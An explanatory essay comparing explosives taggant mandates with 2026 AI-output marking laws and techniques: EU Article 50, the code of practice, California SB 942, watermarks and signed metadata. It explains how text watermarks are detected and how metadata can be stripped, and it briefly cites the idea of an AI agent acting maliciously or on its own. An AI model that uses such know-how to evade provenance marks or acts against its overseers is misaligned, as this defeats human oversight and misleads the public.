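# Compulsory marking of explosives as a precedent for mandatory marking of AI output

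## How marks are put into explosives and AI output, and how they are read

A marking mandate is a law that requires the makers of a product to add something to it, or to its package or file, so that others can later tell what it is or where it came from. Governments have argued over marking mandates for explosives since the 1970s. Switzerland has had one for commercial explosives since 1980, a 1991 treaty requires marking of plastic explosives, and the United States ran a large trial of a broader rule but did not adopt it.

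A similar duty now covers artificial intelligence. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) states that the transparency duties in the European Union's AI Act apply from 2 August 2026. One of them requires providers, the companies that offer AI systems, to mark what their systems generate in a machine-readable form that reveals its artificial origin, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

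The explosives rules are decades old, long enough to have succeeded or failed, while the AI rules are only a few months old. The older record is therefore worth consulting, although dynamite and text have little in common physically. How far that record can guide AI marking depends a good deal on how the marks work.

### Two jobs

A mark can help people find a dangerous or deceptive thing before it does harm, and can help them trace it afterwards to whoever made or bought it. *Taggants in Explosives* (1980), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which then advised the US Congress on technology, distinguished these two uses in its foreword. One proposed additive would give off a vapour that an airport machine could detect from a closed suitcase. The other would survive the explosion and carry a code that gave investigators a lead once they recovered it from the debris. The Senate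 bill at the time would have required both.

People called both additives "taggants", which caused confusion. The National Research Council's *Containing the Threat from Illegal Bombings* (1998), which Congress ordered after the Oklahoma City bombing, therefore used "detection marker" for the additive that helps find a bomb and "identification taggant" for the one that helps trace it.

An additive that works well for detecting explosives may be useless for tracing them after a blast, and vice versa. The National Research Council noted that military explosive containing a detection marker leaves the same products after detonation as unmarked explosive, so the marker doesn't help an investigator at the crater. A coded plastic chip gives off no vapour for an airport machine to sample.

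### The identification taggant

The best-studied identification taggant is a plastic chip that the 3M Company developed in the 1970s and Microtrace later took over. The Office of Technology Assessment described a chip about 0.12 millimetres thick and 0.40 millimetres across at its widest, made of eight layers of coloured melamine plastic. The order of the colours is the code. About 6 million codes remain after excluding those that put hard-to-distinguish colours next to each other. One face of the chip glows under an ultraviolet lamp and the other contains iron powder, only to make the chip easier to find in rubble.

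The maker stirs the taggant chips into the explosive during production. At a Swiss dynamite plant that a National Research Council delegation visited in 1997, workers mixed the explosive liquid with nitrocellulose, added wood meal and aluminium, then ammonium nitrate, and put the taggants in last. American trials used 0.05 per cent of taggant by weight. The Swiss use 0.025 per cent in dynamite and ammonium nitrate explosives, and 0.05 per cent in plastic explosives, whose hotter detonation destroys more of the chips. A pound of taggant holds about 3 million chips, so a pound of explosive contains roughly 1,500 chips at 0.05 per cent and 750 at 0.025 per cent. The Swiss laboratory considers the lower dose marginal and would like to double it.

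A detonation reaches about 3,000 °C, but only for an instant, and a fair number of chips survive. Many crack, usually across the layers, so a fragment still shows the whole sequence of colours.

In theory an investigator could then find the chips with a magnet and a lamp and read them on the spot through a low-power microscope. The Office of Technology Assessment already doubted this in 1980, and Swiss practice has borne the doubt out. Swiss police do not look for taggants at the scene. They leave it to the Scientific Research Service, a forensic laboratory in Zurich, whose method the National Research Council recorded in some detail:

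1. Staff collect debris within three to five metres of the centre of the crater and vacuum the centre itself. The explosion throws heavy parts such as timers far away, but the drop in pressure behind it sucks light material, chips included, back into the crater.
2. They sieve the debris into four grades and draw a magnet through the finest, which picks up the chips along with other magnetic grit.
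3. They put the magnetic part into a saturated solution of zinc chloride, in which the chips float.
4. They read the order of the colours under a microscope.
5. They check the code against their own records and against a stored sample of the explosive, and ask the manufacturer to whom it sold that batch.

The laboratory wants at least ten chips. If it cannot find them, it concludes that the bomber used an explosive without taggants.

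The last of those steps turns a colour code into a lead, and it depends entirely on paperwork, much of which is older than the taggant. Since 1970 American manufacturers have printed the date, shift, maker and product on each cartridge of cap-sensitive high explosive (explosive that a blasting cap alone can set off, such as dynamite), and manufacturers and distributors have kept matching sales records. When an agent recovers an unexploded bomb, a federal tracing centre passes the printed code to the manufacturer, the manufacturer names the distributors or customers who received that lot, and the distributors name the people who bought it from them. Because the code is on the wrapper, a bomber can throw it away or let the bomb destroy it. A taggant puts the same sort of code inside the explosive, where it can survive the blast.

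Tracing a taggant produces a list of last legal purchasers, because one shift's output may go through several distributors to many quarries and builders, and a thief may have robbed any of them. The Office of Technology Assessment admitted that the material it had sent to police chiefs with a questionnaire had wrongly suggested that a taggant would identify a single last legal purchaser.

The length of the list of buyers depends on how often the maker changes the code. The Office of Technology Assessment compared a new code for each year's production of a product, for each shift's production, and for each 10,000-pound batch. Police would learn from the yearly code what the explosive was and who made it, but the code would not lead them directly to a list of buyers. The shift code would yield a list, and the batch code a somewhat shorter one. In Switzerland, each manufacturer uses one code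 for all its products and changes it every six months, or sooner if it has made enough explosive in the meantime. Swiss retailers do not note the code on their receipts, so the laboratory learns only the maker and the period, and must check everyone who bought in that time.

Westinghouse produced a ceramic grain that survived better than the 3M chip. Its code was a mixture of rare-earth compounds that glow at different wavelengths, so a laboratory could read it from even a small fragment. But the grain offered only about 3,000 basic codes, and it was so gritty that it made explosives easier to set off unless the maker coated every grain in plastic. A mark of this kind has to survive rough treatment, hold enough information and leave the product fit for use, and improving one of these tends to worsen another. Designers of AI watermarks face much the same problem.

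### The detection marker

Airport machines that sniff for explosives rely on vapour, and plastic explosives give off almost none. The best-known plastic explosive, the American military's C-4, is 91 per cent RDX, a powerful high explosive, and 9 per cent plasticiser. RDX's vapour pressure, a measure of how readily it evaporates, is about 1.4 billionths of a torr at room temperature (ordinary air pressure is 760 torr). The National Research Council said it was essentially impossible for commercial detectors to pick up RDX vapour from hidden C-4.

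Manufacturers mark explosives that barely evaporate by mixing in a chemical that evaporates more readily. One such chemical, DMNB (2,3-dimethyl-2,3-dinitrobutane), has a vapour pressure of about two thousandths of a torr, about 1.5 million times that of the explosive itself. The National Research Council described the gain in detectability as "essentially a million-fold". A detector needs only picograms (trillionths of a gram) of DMNB.

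One common type of detector, the ion mobility spectrometer, distinguishes molecules by how long they take to travel down a tube. It draws in air, removes the oxygen and water vapour, gives many of the remaining molecules an electric charge, and uses an electric field to pull them down the tube against a stream of gas. If a burst of charge reaches the far end at the time expected for the marker, the machine raises an alarm.

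A detection marker only works if few innocent things set off the detector. DMNB has no known industrial use, so a suitcase that gives off its vapour very probably holds marked explosive. When the Swiss tried other markers in emulsion explosives, as part of an international experiment, the people detected were explosives workers and users of heart medicine. A marker must also evaporate fast enough for a machine to detect and slowly enough to last for years in storage. Two related chemicals, o-MNT and p-MNT, evaporate faster than DMNB, but they smell, give workers headaches and are easier to drive off with heat. Tests predicted that DMNB at 1 per cent by weight would last more than twenty years in an inch-thick block of C-4, but for a considerably shorter time in thin sheets.

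ICAO's *Convention on the Marking of Plastic Explosives for the Purpose of Detection* (1991), a treaty from the United Nations body for civil aviation, lists the chemicals permitted as markers and the minimum concentration of each. The parties removed o-MNT from the list in 2002 and raised the minimum for DMNB from 0.1 to 1.0 per cent in 2005. The treaty applies only to mouldable or flexible explosives whose high-explosive ingredient has a vapour pressure below a fixed limit, which makes them hard to smell. An explosive whose normal recipe already contains enough of a listed chemical counts as marked.

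The treaty's experts chose chemicals that existing detectors could find, perhaps having learned from the failed American programme of the 1970s. Researchers in that programme had favoured perfluorinated liquids in microscopic capsules, which required machines that nobody had yet built.

Every maker who uses DMNB adds the same molecule, so an alarm indicates that a bag probably contains a plastic explosive, but not who made or bought it. The absence of an alarm is even less informative. The National Research Council warned that because unmarked explosives will always be around, failure to detect a marker "cannot be taken as proof that no explosives are present".

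### Marks on AI output

AI providers have several ways of marking what their systems generate, and the main difference between them is where the information sits.

A visible label is a notice, such as a line of text or a logo, that tells people AI made the content. They can identify the content as AI-made without any instrument. DLA Piper treats this as disclosure and keeps the word "marking" for signals that machines read. Explosives once had a rough equivalent. In 1980, all dynamite that legally entered New York had to be red, which helped the authorities control lawful use there but did not help them track bombers. Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024) point out in *SoK*, a survey of watermarking, that visible marks can spoil an image and that skilled users or automatic tools can remove them.

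The leading standard for signed metadata that travels with a file is Content Credentials, from the industry coalition C2PA. The generating software writes a short statement of how it made the file and attaches a cryptographic signature, which it computes from the file and the statement with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if someone has since altered the file or the statement. The EU's voluntary code of practice calls for signed and time-stamped metadata, and IPTC, the news industry's standards body, considers C2PA the only technology that fits the description.

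Signed metadata can help with both detection and tracing, because a platform can check it when a user uploads a file and it can name the tool that made the file. Like the code on a dynamite wrapper, it is precise and trustworthy as long as it stays attached. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan point out in *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) that a user can easily strip the metadata before posting. To catch this, a platform would have to treat missing metadata as suspicious, which would be fair only if authentic photographs and human writing carried metadata too.

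A watermark is a signal placed in the content itself, as a taggant is placed in an explosive. A detector can find it, but a person normally cannot notice it. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) describes Google's SynthID, which covers images, video, audio and text, and whose designers intend the signal to survive cropping, compression, filters and screenshots. In contrasting watermarks with metadata, Susser and colleagues write that a digital signature should break when someone alters the document, while an AI watermark should remain detectable after considerable alteration.

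Older digital watermarks were added to finished works, whereas the newer kind is added while the system is generating its output. This matters most for text. Software can slightly alter a photograph's millions of pixels without anyone seeing, but every character in a paragraph is visible, and swapping in synonyms afterwards can change the meaning. A language model writes by choosing one word (strictly, one word fragment) at a time from a range of plausible candidates, and the watermark slightly constrains those choices.

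In a simplified marking scheme, the provider's software uses a secret key and the words just before each new word to put half of the vocabulary on a list. The list changes at every step and looks random to anyone without the key. The software then tilts the model's choice slightly towards listed words, so that when two words would do equally well, the model usually picks the listed one.

Later, someone with the key tests a passage of 200 words. A writer who never used the system knows nothing of the lists, so about half of the words, 100, should fall on them by chance. Chance varies, and the usual measure of how much is the standard deviation, the square root of 200 × 0.5 × 0.5, which is about 7.1. A count of 93 or 107 would surprise nobody. The detector counts 140. The score is

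z = (140 − 100) / 7.07 ≈ 5.7

The count is 5.7 standard deviations above what chance predicts. The probability that chance alone would produce a count that high, called the p-value, is about one in a hundred million. The p-value is how often unmarked text would score that high, not the probability that this passage came from AI. The calculation assumes that each word falls on its list independently of the others, so a real detector has to handle repeated phrases carefully.

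A shorter passage gives weaker evidence. If the passage had 50 words and 35 were on the list, the share would still be 70 per cent, but the p-value would be about one in 300. A school that tested 3,000 short answers at that threshold, all by honest students, should expect about ten false positives. The Swiss laboratory presumably requires ten chips to guard against a similar error, such as being misled by a stray chip from an earlier blast.

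The strength of a watermark also depends on the kind of writing. Susser and colleagues explain that computer code generally carries a weaker signal than a story because the next symbol in a program is often forced, leaving no alternatives to favor. A provider could strengthen the signal, but the prose would become odder. Some newer methods avoid this problem by using the key to steer the model's random choice of each word without changing the odds of any word. Susser and colleagues report proofs that nobody without the key can tell the result from ordinary output. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) also reports that experts reject the complaint that watermarks degrade AI writing.

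The simplest text watermarks are used for detection. They show that a passage probably came from a system that uses a certain key, which may point to one provider. Zhao and colleagues add that a watermark can hold a longer message, enough to attribute content to a specific model. As with DMNB, failing to find a watermark proves little. Southern (2026) stresses in *What A Claude Watermark Can & Can't Tell You About Authorship* that text without the mark may still be AI-generated.

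Tracing AI output past the provider to a user requires records, and the provider's log plays the role of the explosives maker's sales ledger. The provider keeps a copy, or a compact fingerprint, of everything its system generates and compares suspect items with these records. If the log also holds account details, a match leads to an account, which is closer to identifying one person than any taggant gets. The EU code includes logging as an optional measure. Zhao and colleagues list three drawbacks: logging requires storage and coordination between companies, it exposes private conversations, and it cannot cover open-source models, which people run on their own machines. A log must also record what every customer made, whereas a taggant scheme needs only a record of who bought which batch.

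Providers can combine these methods. *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic signed the EU code and began marking the output of its Claude models worldwide in August 2026. *Claude will now watermark all content generated using its tools* (Uko, 2026) reports that the company uses invisible watermarks and signed metadata together.

### The explosives rules in outline

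- 1977–79: The US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms ran a pilot in which four companies added 3M chips to 6.4 million pounds of packaged explosives. These are the dates in ATF's *Progress Report*; the National Research Council has the pilot ending in 1980. Congress then required no taggants and halted the bureau's research on them.
- 1980: Switzerland began to require identification taggants in commercial explosives. Microtrace's *Marking substance for use in explosives* puts the Swiss laboratory's use of its chips at more than 30 years.
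- 1991: States signed the convention on plastic explosives in Montreal on 1 March. It entered into force on 21 June 1998.
- 1998: The National Research Council advised against making identification taggants compulsory in the United States for the time being, and no such requirement followed.

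## What AI marking laws require in December 2026

Three documents with different legal force set out the European Union's rules on marking AI output. Article 50 of the AI Act is binding law. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets the article, although only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. Companies may sign a code of practice, which turns the article's general terms into fairly specific engineering instructions.

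### The duty on providers

Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their technical solutions must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". In judging feasibility, providers may take account of the type of content, the cost, and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

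The Commission holds that a provider must meet both duties in the paragraph, so a company that watermarks every image but gives nobody the means to read the watermark has not complied. The guidelines give each of the four adjectives a separate meaning. An effective solution finds the provider's own marks and lets people tell AI output from other content. A reliable one gives correct answers on unaltered content, and a robust one still does so after ordinary editing or a deliberate attack. An interoperable one works across different companies' systems.

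The Commission reads "technically feasible" fairly strictly. A provider need not use a technique that nobody has finished developing or put on the market. But feasibility does not depend on the provider's own resources, so a small company cannot use a lack of engineers as an excuse for not adopting a readily available technique. The state of the art means what the field accepts as good practice, which excludes experimental methods, and providers must keep up as it advances. The Commission considers cost separately. It accepts that an expensive solution sometimes adds too little to be worth requiring, and in a few narrow cases it lets providers rely on weaker marks such as metadata alone.

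### Who counts as a provider

A provider is anyone, wherever they are based, who develops an AI system or has one developed and offers it in the EU under their own name, free or for a fee. A foreign provider also falls under the Act if people use its system's output in the EU, unless that use was incidental or the provider could not have foreseen it. A firm that retrains another company's system and offers it under its own brand also becomes a provider.

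Open-source AI systems are not exempt from Article 50, but the article doesn't cover bare models. A company that publishes only a model's weights therefore has no duty to mark anything, though the Commission encourages it to build marking into the model. The duty falls on whoever turns the weights into a product. An equivalent explosives rule would bind makers of dynamite but not suppliers of its ingredients.

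The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal activity from the labelling duty. The Commission applies this exemption to people who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and share them on social media. The AI system's provider, if there is one, must still ensure that the system marks the files. Online platforms that only host other people's content have no duties under Article 50, though the Commission strongly encourages them to preserve any marks on that content.

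### Which content, and the exceptions

The guidelines exempt several kinds of output from marking, the largest being source code and its comments. The Commission reasons that Article 50(2) exists to protect people from deception, whereas programmers write code for machines to execute. Providers also need not mark single words, image captions, messages that pass only between machines, or a model's intermediate reasoning. In film, game and advertising production, they need to mark only the final output.

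Article 50(2) does not apply where the system only assists with standard editing, where it does not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning, or where the law authorises its use for detecting and prosecuting crime. Correcting grammar, cropping a picture or removing red eye therefore needs no mark, but summarising a document or inserting a person into a photograph needs one. A text or picture that a person and a system made together counts as synthetic content if the system's part went beyond standard editing.

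It is not always clear which edits need a mark. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's side-by-side summary of the three documents, lists converting a photograph to black and white both among the edits that need no mark and among the alterations that do, and notes that the guidelines do not resolve such cases. The editing exception could easily become the most disputed part of the law, since so much everyday AI use consists of improving something a person has already made.

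### Visible labels

Article 50(4) separately binds deployers, the people and organisations that use AI professionally. They must tell their audience when an image, recording or video is a deepfake, meaning that it resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. They must also disclose when AI wrote text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The text needs no label if a person takes legal responsibility for publishing it and either someone with relevant knowledge has reviewed its substance, not just its spelling, or an editor has exercised real control over it.

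The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the audience must be able to notice a deployer's disclosure without any special tool, so the deployer cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark. Under the code, deployers show an icon with the letters "AI", or an equivalent label, and open an audio deepfake with a short spoken disclaimer. According to Orrick, a notice that appears only in the end credits comes too late. For evidently artistic or satirical works, the deployer must still disclose the deepfake, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work.

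### The code of practice

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) is based on the premise that no single marking technique currently meets all four requirements. Signatories therefore add signed, time-stamped metadata to audio, images, video and text inside files such as PDFs, along with a watermark in case someone strips the metadata. A single layer of marking is enough for a product that keeps its output inside a closed device.

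Text in a chat window cannot carry metadata, so marking it depends entirely on the watermark. The code requires a watermark on passages longer than 200 tokens (word fragments), roughly 150 English words. It does not require a mark on shorter text, which would give a detector weaker evidence.

Bontcheva and colleagues concede that text watermarks are less reliable, and they let signatories withhold the text detector from the general public for now. Verified experts, including regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organisations, must still get access. A school may therefore be able to check an essay while a parent cannot check a suspicious letter.

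For everything else, the detector must be available free of charge to anyone who may be exposed to the content. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who submit very large numbers of requests. The detection service must delete uploaded content immediately after checking it. A company that closes down must hand its detector to the authorities so they can still read marks on older material.

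Most watermarks can currently be read only with their maker's detector, so someone checking a dubious photograph might have to try one company after another. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make this easier, for example by adding a publicly readable mark that points to the right detector, or by running a shared detector. The law firm Freshfields notes that the second draft required a publicly readable watermark for audio, images and video. The final text makes it one of the options.

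The code is stricter about removing metadata than about removing watermarks. Signatories must do their best to keep existing metadata when a marked file passes through their system, and their terms must forbid users to strip it or tamper with it. For models under open-source licences, a note in the documentation is enough. Signatories may not sell or promote tools meant to get round machine-readable marks. Article 50 itself does not prohibit the removal of marks.

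An EU mark does not identify the user. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage signatories to record the name of the AI system, the company and the time, and to leave out privacy-sensitive information. If a signatory logs what its system generated, the logs must cover only the output, and the code creates no general duty to keep prompts. A mark with the recommended details would reveal about as much as a Swiss taggant, which shows the maker and the period of manufacture, but would give a far more exact time.

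The code is much vaguer than the explosives treaty about how good a mark has to be. A laboratory can test whether a block of plastic explosive meets the treaty's minimum concentrations, but neither Article 50(2) nor the code fixes the error rate that a watermark detector must achieve. The code's signatories must demonstrate "low error rates" on varied samples and may use internal benchmarks until recognised ones exist. They must also test whether marks survive screenshots, paraphrasing, round-trip translation, and printing and scanning, but the code sets no threshold for passing. This leaves room for the technology to improve, but a regulator who thinks a watermark is too weak will have to argue about what the state of the art allows.

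### Signatories

The European Commission counted 266 signatories on 18 November 2026, up from about 190 at the end of July. Of the 266, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, with some signing both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the provider section, as did Black Forest Labs and Synthesia, which make image and video generators. Many firms not usually thought of as AI developers, such as Lufthansa, also signed it. Amazon, Midjourney, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

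The code is voluntary, and not signing it is not an offence. According to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*, companies that do not sign must show by other means that they meet Article 50, and they can expect more questions from the authorities. They may have to compare their own measures with the code's, point by point. The code will therefore probably serve as the standard for all companies, although adhering to it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

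### Dates and fines

Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026, but providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking output and to offer a detector. A chatbot launched in 2025 could therefore lawfully produce unmarked text through the autumn, while an image generator launched in September 2026 had to mark its output from the first day. The grace period has now ended. Nobody has to mark content generated before August, so a large stock of lawful unmarked material will remain in circulation.

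The maximum fine is €15 million or, for companies with worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, 3 per cent of that turnover. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. The European Commission describes its AI Office's role as limited, but the office is responsible for systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company, which include the best-known chatbots. It is also responsible for AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

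### The United States

American legislators have proposed many marking rules but enacted few. Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watermarking*, searched legislative trackers for January 2022 to 3 January 2025 and collected 43 bills and laws: 32 from 18 American states, 10 from Congress, and the EU AI Act. Two researchers coded each document by what it covered, what it required of whom, and the consequences of noncompliance. Seven of the 43 became law, including the EU Act. Most of the others lapsed when the legislative session ended, and their sponsors can introduce them again. The collection ends before most of the laws now in force took effect, so it is better evidence of what legislators first proposed than of current law.

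Most of the documents, 26, require people who use AI tools to disclose this visibly, usually in a particular setting such as political advertising. Fourteen require the companies that provide the models to mark the models' output, which is the rule that resembles explosives marking. Ten direct government agencies to develop standards, and only seven prohibit removing a mark. Some documents do several of these things. Just over half, 22, include no penalty.

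Many of the bills were also loosely drafted. Seventeen covered any content that AI had touched, with phrases such as "generated in whole or in part". Fábrega and colleagues point out that ordinary spelling correction and phone cameras now use AI, so a literal reading would cover a large share of everyday writing and photography. The EU's exception for standard editing addresses this problem, though its boundary is hard to draw.

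Of the six American state laws in the collection, only California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, requires providers to mark AI output. Four others require users to disclose it, and Florida's deals with standards. As passed in 2024, the California act requires large providers to put a hidden disclosure in what their systems generate, offer users a visible one, and run a public detector that works through a web page and through software. The hidden disclosure must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", again to the extent technically feasible. Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty. The act exempts products that offer only games, films, television or streaming that users did not make.

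In 2025, California's AB 853 moved the Act's starting date from 1 January to 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU's. From 1 January 2027, it will also bar websites that host downloadable models from knowingly offering systems that fail to place the required disclosures. Unlike the EU's rule, this applies to open-weight models at the point of distribution.

The United States has no federal marking mandate. The COPIED Act, a Senate bill that Congress did not pass, would have required providers to attach provenance information to AI content, prohibited removing that information, and treated violations as unfair or deceptive trade practices. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI defined watermarking and asked the Commerce Department for guidance on it, but did not require private companies to mark anything. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

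### China, South Korea and India

Fábrega and colleagues left other jurisdictions out of their count, but they describe China's Cyberspace Administration as perhaps the most notable source of policy elsewhere. China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. They require visible labels on several kinds of AI content and a hidden record in the file's metadata that identifies the service provider. They also forbid anyone from maliciously deleting or forging the labels.

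South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026 and requires companies to tell people when content came from generative AI. India's amended rules for online intermediaries took effect on 20 February 2026. Services that let people create synthetic media must label it prominently, embed metadata in it, and not let users remove either. In all three countries, the service that generates the content has some duty to make its origin visible to people, whereas in the EU that duty falls mainly on the professional who publishes the content.

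### The EU and California compared

| | EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | EU code of practice, for signatories | California SB 942, as amended in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks required | Any machine-readable mark that meets the four quality requirements | Signed metadata and a hidden watermark; watermark alone for chat text over 200 tokens | Hidden disclosure in images, video and audio; visible one at the user's choice |
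| Must the provider offer a detector? | Yes | Yes, free; access to the text detector may be limited to verified experts | Yes, open to the public |
| Is removal banned? | No | Partly: terms of use must forbid stripping metadata | No general ban on users |
| Are open-weight models covered? | Systems built on them are; bare models are not | Makers of bare models may sign voluntarily | Yes, through hosting websites from January 2027 |
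| Does the mark identify the user? | Not required | No; system, company and time recommended | No; provider, system, time and a unique identifier |

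## The case for marking at the point of manufacture

American police and explosives officials argued for marking dynamite in the 1970s on much the same grounds that supporters of AI marking use today. Neither group wrote its argument out as a list, but both rely on roughly six claims:

1. The harm is serious, and existing methods rarely identify whoever caused it.
2. A mark would supply information that investigators or the public cannot easily get otherwise.
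3. Only the maker can put the mark inside the product.
4. Makers will not do this unless the law obliges their competitors to do it too.
5. Most people who misuse the product take whatever is easiest to get, so they will end up using marked goods.
6. Anyone who avoids the mark takes on extra cost or risk.

If all six are true, the law should oblige every maker to mark. Most of the dispute has been over the last two.

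### Explosives

ATF's *A Field Guide to Recovering Explosives Identification Taggants* says that bombings can have an effect on society "greatly out of proportion to the actual danger presented", because they slow commerce and erode people's confidence. The police also rarely solved them. The Office of Technology Assessment reported in 1980 that fewer than 10 per cent of bombings led to a trial, and that courts convicted considerably fewer than half of the defendants. Laboratories could identify the type of explosive in about half of cases, but could name the manufacturer in fewer than a tenth of the cases they studied intensively. Detectives therefore put great effort into tracing parts such as the clock in a timer, even when thousands of people had bought the same model and no shop had recorded their names.

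Marking explosives during manufacture could lead investigators to a list of buyers. ATF's director, G. R. Dickerson, made the case most fully in a statement printed in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Omnibus Antiterrorism Act of 1979* (1979), the record of hearings on the tagging bill. A taggant, Dickerson wrote, gives the investigator "a point at which to start an investigation". Dickerson's example was the bomb that killed 11 people at New York's La Guardia airport in December 1975. More than three years later, investigators still did not know what type of bomb it was. Dickerson also expected that the same code at two scenes would suggest a link between the crimes, and that a taggant could help insurers and claimants settle whether an explosion was deliberate.

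A taggant must go into the explosive mixture, so the manufacturer has to add it. The bill therefore made it unlawful to manufacture explosives without one. Fire marshals, who investigate explosions in many places, endorsed the idea in a statement to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs.

ATF left out ANFO, a cheap mixture of ammonium nitrate and fuel oil that miners use in huge quantities. Criminals rarely used it, and it almost always needs a detonator or a stronger charge to set it off, so ATF planned to put taggants in those instead. It wanted to mark the black and smokeless powders that hobbyists buy for their guns. These made up a tiny share of production but caused seven of the 20 deaths in 1978 for which investigators knew the explosive. Dickerson warned that exempting them would be "an open invitation for the criminal to shift to the powders exclusively".

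That warning fits the claim that most bombers would not bother to avoid taggants only if they would switch to something equally cheap and easy but not to something harder. A mandate then works only if it covers every easy option, and ATF was counting on ANFO not being one of them. The 1995 Oklahoma City bombers used ammonium nitrate, which ATF had never planned to tag, as The Spokesman-Review's *Technology Exists To Trace Explosives* noted. A supporter of tagging told the Los Angeles Times (1995) that taggants would have provided "a good investigative lead" there, but any lead would have had to come from the materials that set off the ammonium nitrate.

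Police leaders gave identification taggants qualified support. The Office of Technology Assessment sent a questionnaire to about 950 members of the International Association of Chiefs of Police, and only about 15 per cent replied, probably those most interested in the subject. About 30 per cent of respondents predicted that taggants would deter more than a quarter of bombers. Almost half predicted an effect that large on people bombing for revenge, but only about a quarter did so for terrorists, professional criminals and psychopaths. Respondents therefore expected taggants to have the least effect on the most dangerous bombers, even though enthusiasts were probably overrepresented in the survey.

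Switzerland requires taggants in explosives, but the Swiss claim less for them than the Americans hoped. Officials at the Zurich laboratory told ATF staff in 1996 and 1997 that strict storage rules, compulsory training and taggants together had a "tremendous deterrent effect" on the theft and misuse of explosives. They repeatedly described the taggant requirement as a small part of a wider law, and said taggants help to build a case but never directly identify the bomber. Although Swiss police solved a larger share of bombings when the explosives were tagged, the officials did not credit taggants with the difference.

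### AI output

The European Commission says its transparency rules are meant to help people recognise AI content and so reduce the risk of deception and manipulation. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, defended the rules in June 2026, saying that "Europeans have a right to know whether what they see, hear or read" came from AI, especially when it can shape public debate, and that transparency protects trust.

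Unlike ATF's argument, the right-to-know argument does not depend on catching anyone, so it can hold despite a good deal of evasion. The taggants in a quarry's dynamite matter only if something goes wrong, and the quarry gains nothing from them, whereas a mark on an honest AI image still gives viewers information they may want.

The case for marking can also overstate what a mark shows. Japan Today's *Made by AI?* described the EU's goal as making sure that Europeans immediately know whether online content is "real or fake". A mark cannot show this, because an AI picture may be an honest illustration and an unmarked photograph may be staged. The code of practice also has a commercial aim, since its objective, as quoted by Munch (2026) in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, begins with improving the EU's internal market.

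The neuroscientist and writer Erik Hoel made an argument closer to ATF's in early 2025, in the newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective. President Trump had just revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and Hoel proposed replacing it with an order to watermark AI output. Hoel gave four reasons:

- Teachers could detect AI-written homework, so degrees would keep their value.
- Independent online forums could find and remove bots.
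- Campaigns and foreign governments could not secretly flood elections with machine-written comments.
- An AI agent acting maliciously, or on its own, would leave a trace wherever it wrote.

Hoel argued that it makes sense for governments to mandate watermarking because it "requires the cooperation of the companies to work". The watermark is made by steering the model's word choices as it generates text, so a school or social network cannot add it afterwards. Hoel also claimed that the policy had "zero downside", which is too strong, since any detector will sometimes flag human writing as AI output.

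### Why firms will not mark alone

If one AI company watermarks its text and its rivals do not, students who want to hide their use of AI and spammers who want to pass as people will move to a rival. The first company loses their business, and the public gains little, because the company's detector now mostly finds people who were not hiding anything. A teacher who finds no watermark learns almost nothing about whether a student used AI. As Hoel put it, "If one company does it, there's not much effect." If the law requires all the large companies to watermark, a single service can run every company's detector, and users have less reason to switch.

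Hoel also thinks companies avoid watermarking because a huge part of their traffic comes from cheating, bots and spam. His evidence is thin, mainly that ChatGPT regains users when students return to school. But the incentive is plausible, and OpenAI did build a text watermark and then shelve it.

Some companies will mark their output before their competitors do. Google was already watermarking Gemini's output in late 2024, as Hoel acknowledged. The argument implies only that voluntary marking will stay patchy, and events since then fit that fairly well. Anthropic began marking its models' output in August 2026, the month the EU duty took effect, and most of the other leading Western developers have voluntarily signed the EU code, which has a binding law behind it.

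Likewise, if only one explosives manufacturer added taggants, it would be charging quarries more for a product that blasted rock no better.

### The airport-screening argument

Supporters of taggants had little direct evidence in 1980 about how bombers would respond, so the Office of Technology Assessment used evidence from airline hijacking. By 1973, American airports were sending every passenger through a metal detector and X-raying or searching carry-on bags. Hijackers had seized an average of 27 flights a year leaving American airports in the previous four years, but they seized one in 1973 and about four a year after that.

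Airport screening was far from perfect, and a determined hijacker could have evaded it. The Federal Aviation Administration put the chance of finding a gun or knife at about 81 per cent. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this was probably too high, because the X-ray operators did extremely dull work for roughly the minimum wage. Yet there were few or no hijackings with smuggled weapons. Guards found thousands of weapons each year, and people abandoned others in bins and potted plants when they saw the checkpoint. The Office of Technology Assessment expected bombers to behave similarly, because each added step or risk makes a person less likely to go through with the crime.

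Some of the fall in hijackings had causes other than screening. Armed marshals flew on the most vulnerable routes for a time, and some foreign governments stopped welcoming hijackers. Hijackings that began abroad, where governments screened passengers less uniformly, fell by about 60 per cent. If American hijackings had fallen only that much, about 11 a year would have remained instead of four, so screening probably accounted for a large part of the fall.

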